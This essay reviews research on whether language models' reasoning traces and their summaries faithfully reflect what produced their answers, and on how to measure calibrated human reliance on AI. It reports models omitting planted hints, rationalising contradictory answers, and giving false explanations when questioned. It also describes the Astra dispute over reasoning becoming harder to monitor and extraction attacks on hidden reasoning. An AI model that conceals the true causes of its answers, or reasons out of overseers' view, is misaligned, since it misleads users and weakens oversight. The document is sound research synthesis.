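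The overall figure may be too high. A human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator did not, and the annotator thought nine of those made no claim about interpretability. Most used traces within a method, for example as a reward signal, without saying that they revealed how the model worked. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, and the annotator would have rejected nearly half of those. Papers that GPT-4o wrongly placed in lower levels could offset some of this. Even half the reported figure would leave more than 100 papers whose claims depend on an assumption that may be untested.

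Barez and colleagues also looked at 276 papers that had interpretability as a central goal. Chain-of-thought was absent from 165 of them, one component of the proposed method in 81, and the interpretability method itself in only 20. Researchers who specialise in explanation therefore seem rarely to treat the trace as the whole explanation.

### Do people meet this standard?

People often give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, so it might seem unfair to demand more of a model. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of psychological experiments. It found that people are sometimes unaware of something that strongly influenced their response, of the response itself, or of the link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their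 actions using general beliefs about what would plausibly cause them. AlMarri and colleagues suspected something similar of the models that seemed to judge a feature's effect from its name.

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more favourable account of verbal reports, arguing that their accuracy depends on what researchers ask for and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can say what they are already attending to. If they have to explain themselves afterwards, they may never have attended to the information the researcher wants, in which case they infer it instead of remembering it. On this view, many of the errors that worried Nisbett and Wilson came from asking the wrong kind of question. Thinking aloud still leaves out whatever a person does automatically, such as how a fluent reader recognises a word.

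By this comparison, a raw trace resembles thinking aloud and a post-hoc explanation resembles an answer to a later interview. That favours the raw trace, but Ericsson and Simon relied on a theory of human memory in which people can readily put into words the information they are attending to. No comparable theory establishes that a language model's words reflect the information it is using. Even if the words affect the answer, they may not do so in the way their meaning suggests.

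Barez and colleagues acknowledge the human parallels and give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard. First, in critical settings, other people can check a person's account against documents and professional licences, while users often accept traces unchecked. Second, training can teach a model to hide its objectives, even if nobody intends it, and people don't normally go through training that separates what they say from what they think. Third, researchers are free to inspect a model's activations, whereas law and morality prevent others from inspecting a person's thoughts at will.

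The point about documents supports checking traces, but not necessarily for faithfulness. A surgeon's records can show that an operation was justified without revealing what prompted the decision. The point about training is more persuasive. People also learn to conceal their motives, but long experience with other people helps us judge when to doubt them, and that experience may not carry over to a system trained differently. Being able to inspect activations shows that a higher standard might be achievable, but not that it is required. Barez and colleagues note that current inspection tools are expensive and do not scale to the most advanced models. Someone using a closed product can no more inspect the model's activations than another person's thoughts.

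### Positions in between

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) proposes the word "exoplanations" for the texts that models produce when users ask them to explain an answer, because these texts stand outside the process they seem to describe. LIME derives its output from the model's behaviour, whereas a language model asked for an explanation runs again and predicts text to suit the request. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer, the new text cannot reflect that process. Even the word "rationalisation" would suggest too much self-examination.

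Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and named databases that supposedly contained them. That answer had no more authority than the citations because it was also ChatGPT output.

Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful. A system could state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer for the user to weigh. In Sarkar's view, people using AI mostly need help deciding whether an output is correct. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, gains more from an account of what the formula does than from an account of the model that wrote it.

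Sarkar's argument fits post-hoc explanations better than raw traces. Sarkar says that asking for an answer and its explanation together makes no essential difference, because the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism. But if a model calculating a triangle's perimeter writes that the third side is 13 cm and then adds 13 to the other sides, that line is part of how it reached 30. The trace may still misrepresent how the model found the 13. Sarkar's argument also depends on the model being unable to access information about its earlier processing. A model writing an explanation can draw on internal states computed from the earlier text, and only experiments can show what those states reveal about that processing.

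Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling raw traces "reasoning" or "thinking", because the usual training rewards correct answers without checking the steps. Phrases such as "wait a minute" may imitate how people work through a problem without serving the same purpose.

Researchers trained models on mazes, their solutions and the steps a standard search algorithm took to find them. Software could check every step the models produced. Even when the models' solutions were correct, their steps were often invalid. Models trained with steps from the wrong mazes solved new mazes as well as models trained with the right steps, or better. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from related results that traces help models perform but have no dependable meaning for end users. The experiments show that a trace can improve answers without being correct. They are weaker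 evidence about commercial models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and might use the meaning of words in ways a maze solver doesn't need to.

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude summaries and records of tool use from their position, and they do not object to research on how traces help a model. They accept that some passages may read as good reasoning, but they claim that this readability may be accidental, so users should base their trust on checking the answer.

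Chalmers (2025), a philosopher, is more hopeful. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, which would record an AI system's goals, beliefs and probabilities over time. Methods that look inside a network can find a pattern associated with a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but have difficulty showing whether the system believes something about the bridge or is merely supposing it. A trace can express this difference because it consists of sentences. If the sentences matched the internal process, the model would in effect be interpreting itself.

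Chalmers adds that traces are often unfaithful, probably leave out a great deal, and apply only to systems that use them. He treats these as difficult problems to work on, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues advise researchers to stop looking for meaning aimed at users. The two positions also concern different audiences. Chalmers separates *explainability*, which serves ordinary people affected by a system, from *interpretability*, which serves scientists, and discusses traces as a tool for scientists. An incomplete trace could mislead users who don't know what is missing, even if it helps scientists who do.

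### Three hard cases

The four requirements come apart most clearly in cases where a text meets some of them and fails others.

| | Produces understanding | Identifies the causes | Gives good reasons | Made to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof that played no part in the answer | Of the mathematics, but not of the model | No | Yes | Only if its purpose was to inform the reader |
| A faithful trace that nobody can read | No | Yes | Possibly, but no reader can tell | No, if it served only the model |
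| An accurate summary of an incomplete trace | In part, and the reader may think it complete | Only in part | Yes, if the reasons it keeps are enough | Yes |

Suppose a model recalls that a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 has a perimeter of 30, and also prints a correct derivation. A student can confirm the answer from the derivation alone. The derivation is much less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for other triangles, because knowing what produced an answer matters most when people want to predict later ones. A model that depended on familiar examples might fail on a triangle with legs of 7 and 11, whose third side is not a whole number.

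A faithful trace might be unreadable because it uses private abbreviations or switches between languages. Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, mixed English and Chinese, and that training it to write more readably reduced its accuracy. By Miller's standard, an unreadable trace explains nothing until someone translates it, even if it is faithful. This suggests that faithfulness alone is not enough for an explanation aimed at users.

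In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found a milder version of this conflict. They trained models on four kinds of trace and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate them. R1's long traces produced the most accurate models but received the lowest rating for interpretability, averaging 3.39 out of 5, and a rating of 4.59 for mental effort. The interpretability rating was still above the middle of the scale, so readers did not find the traces meaningless. The study did not establish that R1's traces were faithful, but it does show that the text that best trains a model may not be the text people find easiest to follow.

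In the third case, suppose a lender's AI refuses a loan partly because of missed payments and partly because of the applicant's postcode, but its raw trace mentions only the payments. A second model summarises the trace accurately, so the applicant reads that missed payments led to the refusal. Comparing the summary with the trace would not reveal the omission, because the trace also leaves out the postcode. A company could therefore truthfully say that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace even when they omit a major cause of the answer.

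### A legal duty to explain

European law already requires explanations of some automated decisions, and a 2025 ruling clarified what they must contain. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate. When she tried to enforce that decision, an expert appointed by another court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula and the value it assigned to her for each factor.

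The EU court required something between these extremes. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in reaching a result such as a credit profile, according to the central passage of the ruling, quoted by the data protection site datenschutz-notizen. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

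The ruling combines two of the four requirements. The account must be faithful, since it has to describe what was "actually applied", and it must be concise and intelligible so that its audience can understand it. A lender that listed sensible grounds for refusing a loan would fall short if its system had relied on something else.

The case was not about a language model, so applying the ruling to traces requires interpretation. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. That could include a loan refusal decided by a language model, but it does not include an answer about a triangle. A raw trace running to thousands of words would probably fail for the same reason as a bare algorithm. A summary could be short and clear enough, but in the postcode example it would not tell the applicant how the lender had used her data.

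A lender could strengthen the summary with the kind of information the court suggested. It could rerun the application with a higher income or fewer missed payments and report how often the decision changed. It would need to run each version several times because a language model's output can vary. This evidence would come from the system's behaviour rather than from the trace. Changing the postcode in the same way could reveal the cause that the trace left out.

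A company that claims trade secrets must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. But a lender that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic may never have had the raw trace. It could hand over a summary of the trace, the application and the decision, and a regulator would still have to test whether the stated reasons led to the refusal.

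## Whether displayed thinking matches what produced the answer

Displayed reasoning can differ from what produced the answer in two ways. The model's raw trace may omit or misdescribe something that affected the answer, and the summary shown to the user may omit or misdescribe something in the raw trace. If a regulator suspects that a lender's AI used an applicant's postcode, and the summary doesn't mention it, the raw trace may have left it out too, or only the summary may have. R1 avoids the second problem by showing its raw trace, but it may still use information that the trace never mentions.

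In the earlier triangle question with the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model answers 32 cm and the screen shows "Finding the third side, then adding up the sides". The user can't tell from this summary why the hint is missing. The raw trace may have included a line such as "the question already gives the total as 32", in which case the summary left out the cause of the answer. Or the raw trace may never have mentioned the hint, in which case even a perfect summary would omit it.

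### The hint test

Researchers usually look for the first gap by changing the input and watching the output, which is the same principle LIME uses. For the triangle, this test has four steps.

1. Ask the question many times without a hint. A competent model almost always answers 30 cm.
2. Add the hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and ask the same number of times again.
3. Keep the runs in which the model answers 32 cm. It would hardly ever give that answer unprompted, so the hint caused nearly all of these changes.
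4. Read the traces from those runs and count how many give the hint as a reason for the answer.

The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of hint-driven answer changes that the trace admits:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose trace credits the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and ten of those 40 traces mention it, the rate is 25%. The other 60 runs don't count, although the hint may have affected them too, for instance by making the model check its addition. The test is appealing because the experimenter added the hint and so knows one cause of the answer for certain, without looking inside the model.

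Barez and colleagues trace the evidence back to experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

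In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with more direct hints, such as a statement that the answer is C. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models left the hint out of most traces, but Barez and colleagues describe them as "almost never" acknowledging it, which is too strong for R1. Both models date from early 2025, and developers have changed their training methods several times since, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

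Barez and colleagues describe another experiment, which examined a model's internal computation in such a case. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its trace derived 4 in several steps, one of which produced the value 0.8. The analysis showed that the model had started from the 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would lead there, whereas someone reading the trace would have thought that the model calculated 0.8 first and reached 4 from it.

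Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. There are at least two reasons to take this seriously. First, a trace can leave out a cause without giving a false account. A model that copies 32 from the hint may really have calculated the third side in the way its trace describes. Second, the test counts only answers that a planted hint has changed, so an acknowledgement rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of all traces are unfaithful. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, but the danger depends on how the trace is used. One unmentioned cause is enough to mislead an applicant about why a lender refused a loan, but it may matter very little to a student learning how to find the third side.

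### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few people plant false hints in their questions, although many include their own guess, which is similar. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They used pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs in which the same answer to both could make sense. They put each question in the remaining 4,834 pairs to 15 models from six developers, ten times per model.

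One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, its stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model was inclined to answer no and produced an argument to fit.

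Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned at least slightly towards yes or towards no, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7%. Rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84%.

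More thinking was not always better, however. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly. The model invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget.

Two differences between the tests help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 left most hints out of their traces but almost never failed this test. First, Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many that a model can answer from knowledge without any lean affecting the answer. Second, the test by Arcuschin and colleagues detects only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction. A model would pass if it answered from memory which of two films came out first but wrote a trace that worked it out from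 other facts. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also consider the possibility that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and that the trace accurately reflects those facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning, but they say they have not established the direction of cause and effect.

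### Putting words into the trace

Both of these tests change the question, whereas Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the trace itself in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists that nearly always include a predictable item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Some insertions gave an extreme reason to leave the item out ("I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN"). Others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The experiment produced 45,000 answers, with 50 lists run 100 times in each of three conditions for each model.

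The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and used another model to judge whether the reply disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Lists the item normally | Lists it after an extreme insertion | Lists it after a plausible insertion | Admits the extreme reason | Admits the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
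| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first result is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from raw traces, because it shows that their content can affect the answer, though not that every sentence does. The researchers wrote the instruction to leave Einstein out, and it is unusually easy to follow, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a trace can affect the answer than that ordinary traces usually do.

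The second result is that models, when asked afterwards about Einstein, typically gave a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the insertion, such as aiming for a diversity of fields. In these cases the raw trace was the better guide because the real reason appeared at the top. A user who saw only the answer and then asked for an explanation would have received a false one.

The admission rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues write that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they count 30,000 follow-ups, one for every answer with an insertion. If they also asked models that had listed the item, the count includes cases with no omission to admit. R1's true rate for plausible reasons could then be as high as 63% (35.3 ÷ 56.4), but its rate for extreme reasons would still be low, at about 7%.

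### Steps that change nothing and steps that don't follow

A trace can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and treated the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps, though agreement ranged from 4% for one model on planning problems to over 90% for some models on other sets.

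In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal barely moved during the step. The model had apparently already reached a conclusion and kept writing text that looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on the accuracy of the final answers, which suggests that the models did not need that text to reach them.

Agreement in timing is a demanding standard, and arguably the wrong one for some traces. A student may see at once that the perimeter is 30 cm, then write out the working and state the total on the last line. Li and colleagues would count most of those lines as mismatches, even if every line were true and the student would have changed the answer on finding an error. Their replacement test partly answers this objection, and they say that "confabulated", their label for such steps, describes the timing and doesn't mean the steps serve no purpose.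 But a user who sees "let me double-check" may reasonably believe that the answer is still open when it is often already fixed.

Elsewhere the written steps matter but contain errors. In Barez and colleagues' example with the triangle, a model calculates the third side as 16 cm, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. The 13 came from something outside the written steps. A careful reader can catch this contradiction, but other shortcuts leave no sign in the text. Researchers who examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

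*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often invalid steps accompany correct answers. Ordinary prose is hard to check by machine, so the study used artificial grade-school problems for which software can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. Its small model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, was trained only on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On such problems, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. The model answered 58% of problems with 23 operations correctly, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace.

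More than half of these invalid traces contained no errors of arithmetic or form. For example, one problem in the set happens to have 21 manatees per salt marsh and 21 salivary glands per manatee. If a trace uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands to count a manatee's organs, the total is still correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace may accurately record an invalid calculation, or the model may have used a sensible method that it did not write down. Their finding is more directly relevant to justification, because it shows that a correct answer does not mean the steps above it are good, especially on problems harder than those in the training data. The finding also comes from a very small model with one narrow skill, so the 31.6% is weak evidence of how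 often a commercial model's steps fail.

### Why hard problems may be different

Most of these failures involve answers the model could reach without writing anything down. There is a good argument that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer.

A language model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. This caps how many operations it can carry out in sequence before producing a token, a limit researchers call depth. The model can use its internal states from earlier tokens, but this does not let it carry out more operations in sequence, because only written tokens enter again at the first layer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that for a longer problem, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak,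 2025) describes this as lucky for AI safety, because transformers, the standard design for language models, must put some of their reasoning into text on difficult tasks.

An experiment by Puduppully and colleagues fits the argument well. They trained models on traces that belonged to different problems, so nothing the models wrote could help them solve each problem. These models still solved almost every problem of up to four operations, presumably by computing the answers within their layers. At 15 operations they solved about 20%, barely above the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero. A model trained on matching traces solved 98.8%.

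The necessity argument has limits that matter for displays because a trace can help a model even if its words don't carry their ordinary meaning, as in the maze experiments. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the training traces, the resulting model matched the original on the hardest problems, although the checker found none of its traces valid.

The argument also applies only to influences that a model needs many steps to use. Copying 32 from a hint or marking down an applicant for a postcode takes almost none. A trace might therefore show a long calculation faithfully and still omit the hint that determined the final result. This is a reason to expect more unfaithfulness in hint tests than in tests of the calculation itself.

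Li and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Writing a trace tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where the written and internal answers were furthest apart in time. The two findings are compatible if a model needs only some of its trace. In one of their planning examples, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had settled on the answer after the first step and kept writing. It may have needed that first step, while the measure counts everything after it as a mismatch. The model's need for its trace would then be a reason to trust only a few lines of a long trace, and a reader has no easy way to tell which.

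### From the raw trace to the summary

The second gap exists because companies withhold raw traces, which OpenAI did partly to keep the first gap small. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in the essay *An Alien Mind* that the company hid o1's trace mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure", meaning training that could make the trace more presentable but less informative, and that preventing distillation was secondary. By this reasoning, the raw trace stays informative because users see a summary instead, but they can benefit from this only if the summary conveys what the trace contains.

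Outsiders know little about whether displayed thinking matches what produced the answer, beyond Anthropic's assurance that the displayed text keeps the key ideas. The most informative evidence comes from research with a different purpose. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with exact traces from a stronger model and some with high-level summaries. The models trained on exact traces did better, so the summaries left out something useful for solving the problems. The missing content may have been routine arithmetic, abandoned attempts or the real reason for a choice, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries left out anything a user would want to know.

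The result also shows that a company has a commercial reason to keep its summaries vague, because the more fully a summary conveys the raw trace, the more it helps rivals copy the model.

OpenAI has become much better at keeping its models' original reasoning private. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning in the company's own tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This protects against distillation, but it also removes an unofficial way for outsiders to compare a summary with the original. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process goes wrong.

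Sometimes there is no summary to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, evaluated GPT-6 Astra through the interface ordinary customers use. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI was unsure whether the same would happen in normal use. A product that displays these summaries could show no reasoning for most of a long task, even though the model was still producing a trace.

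The two gaps compound. Suppose a model's raw trace mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions (the 80% is invented for illustration). The user would then learn of the hint in only 20% of the cases where it changed the answer (0.25 × 0.80). A better summariser could raise this to at most 25%, unless it also received the question and inferred the hint's influence.

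No figure is available for how often summaries keep a trace's mention of a hint. Researchers could measure this by planting hints in prompts, collecting the traces that mention them and counting how many of the summaries do too. Anyone can try this on gpt-oss, whose raw traces are open, with their own summariser. Only the companies can run the test on the summarisers in their own products.

### The dispute over Astra

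The necessity argument assumes that a model can do only a limited amount of computation between tokens. That assumption became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra with a technique that would make the model reveal less of its thinking. *Recurrent depth* passes information through some of the same layers more than once before the model produces a token, so the model can perform more successive operations per token and has less need to write out its reasoning.

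Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that several experts expected rival companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Researchers call unreadable internal reasoning "neuralese".

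Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep would still have to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki did not deny using it. The argument was partly between former allies, as Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate and report how far people can monitor their models' traces.

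OpenAI's system card for Astra, published the same week, reports a test relevant to the dispute, in which AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and did not let them write any reasoning. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is roughly the time a person needs for problems the model has a 50% chance of solving. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

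Even a much smaller rise would make Pachocki's reply less reassuring. Depth limits how many operations a model can perform in succession, but a better model may do more with each one. Astra could therefore be at most twice as deep as GPT-4 and still solve problems without writing out the steps that earlier models had to write out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

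Pachocki had also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and later work partly supports this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. The critics were therefore right that design matters, but avoiding recurrent depth would only slow the trend. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues the point about initial training more strongly and wants every leading laboratory to publish the figures for its own models. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was describing a general weakening of the properties that let people monitor AI systems.

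These researchers mostly care about catching dangerous behaviour, but the trend also affects what ordinary users see. A text display can show only what the model writes, and the model has to write for fewer and fewer problems. Astra does not need a trace for the triangle, and may not need one for a problem that would take a good student half an hour. If it writes one anyway, the necessity argument is no reason to think that the answer depended on it.

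AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. A summarising model has to turn those phrases into plain sentences. Where it guesses at their meaning, the user will read a fluent account of something that was unclear in the raw trace.

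## How to measure whether trust in an AI is well placed

How a thought trace affects readers and whether it is faithful are separate questions. Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment depending on what they measure.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Engineers faced this problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on, that trust influences but doesn't determine. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they trust their own skill slightly less.

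People can rely on automation too much or too little, and researchers who study AI advice call these errors overreliance and underreliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

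Lee and See also distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, while resolution is how sharply that trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose an AI gets half of a set of exam questions right. A student who believes this has an accurate overall impression of the AI, but if they toss a coin to decide whether to accept each answer, they will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. *Discrimination*, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, is similar to resolution but applies to single answers. To have high trust where the AI is right and low trust where it is wrong, the student needs discrimination as well as an accurate overall impression.

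### Why more trust or more agreement is not enough

Stated trust is the easiest thing to measure, but it often differs from behaviour. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because asking it was socially easier. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports several studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour. It adds that researchers often write their own trust questions without checking that the questions measure trust.

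Satisfaction has the same weakness. People preferred the *Frogger* robot that gave reasons, although it played no better than the other two.

People can agree with an AI without relying on it. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated how much they had relied on a model's prediction. In 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed, they gave a rating below 3 out of 7, which suggests that they had mostly followed their own judgment. For this reason, many experiments now ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite incorrect advice.

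Even genuine reliance may be misplaced. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right.

Users can agree with an AI more often, and report more trust in it, without getting better at judging its answers. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Without a trace, a user accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. With a trace, the user accepts 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 50% to 70%, and the user may well report more trust. But the user judges 60 answers correctly in both cases, because with the trace they accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones.

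The share of correct judgments can mislead too. If the AI gets 90 questions out of 100 right, a user who accepts every answer without reading it will be correct 90% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Separating how much people accept from what they accept

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two sources of error. They define a person's reliance level as

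γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

The condition matters because when the person and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. Performance can suffer because γ is too high or too low, or because the person follows the AI in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 70 of them. Someone who follows the AI on 70 questions relies on it at a reasonable rate. But if they choose those 70 at random, they will be right on only about 58 questions (49 where they follow the AI and 9 where they keep their own answer). If they followed the AI every time, they would be right on 70. To reliably do better than that, they would need some information that helps them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

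Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a simpler way to separate the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice, building on work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice counts as a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and F as the false alarm rate, the two measures are

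d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The theory assumes that the reader forms an impression of how likely each answer is to be right, and accepts the answer if that impression is above some threshold. Right answers tend to make better impressions than wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. A reader with a d′ of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A reader with a d′ of 1 and no bias would accept about 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones.

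The value of c describes where the reader sets the threshold. A negative c means a general tendency to accept (*acceptance bias*), and a positive c means a tendency to reject. The best threshold depends on the AI. If the AI is nearly always right, a reader with poor discrimination should accept most of its answers.

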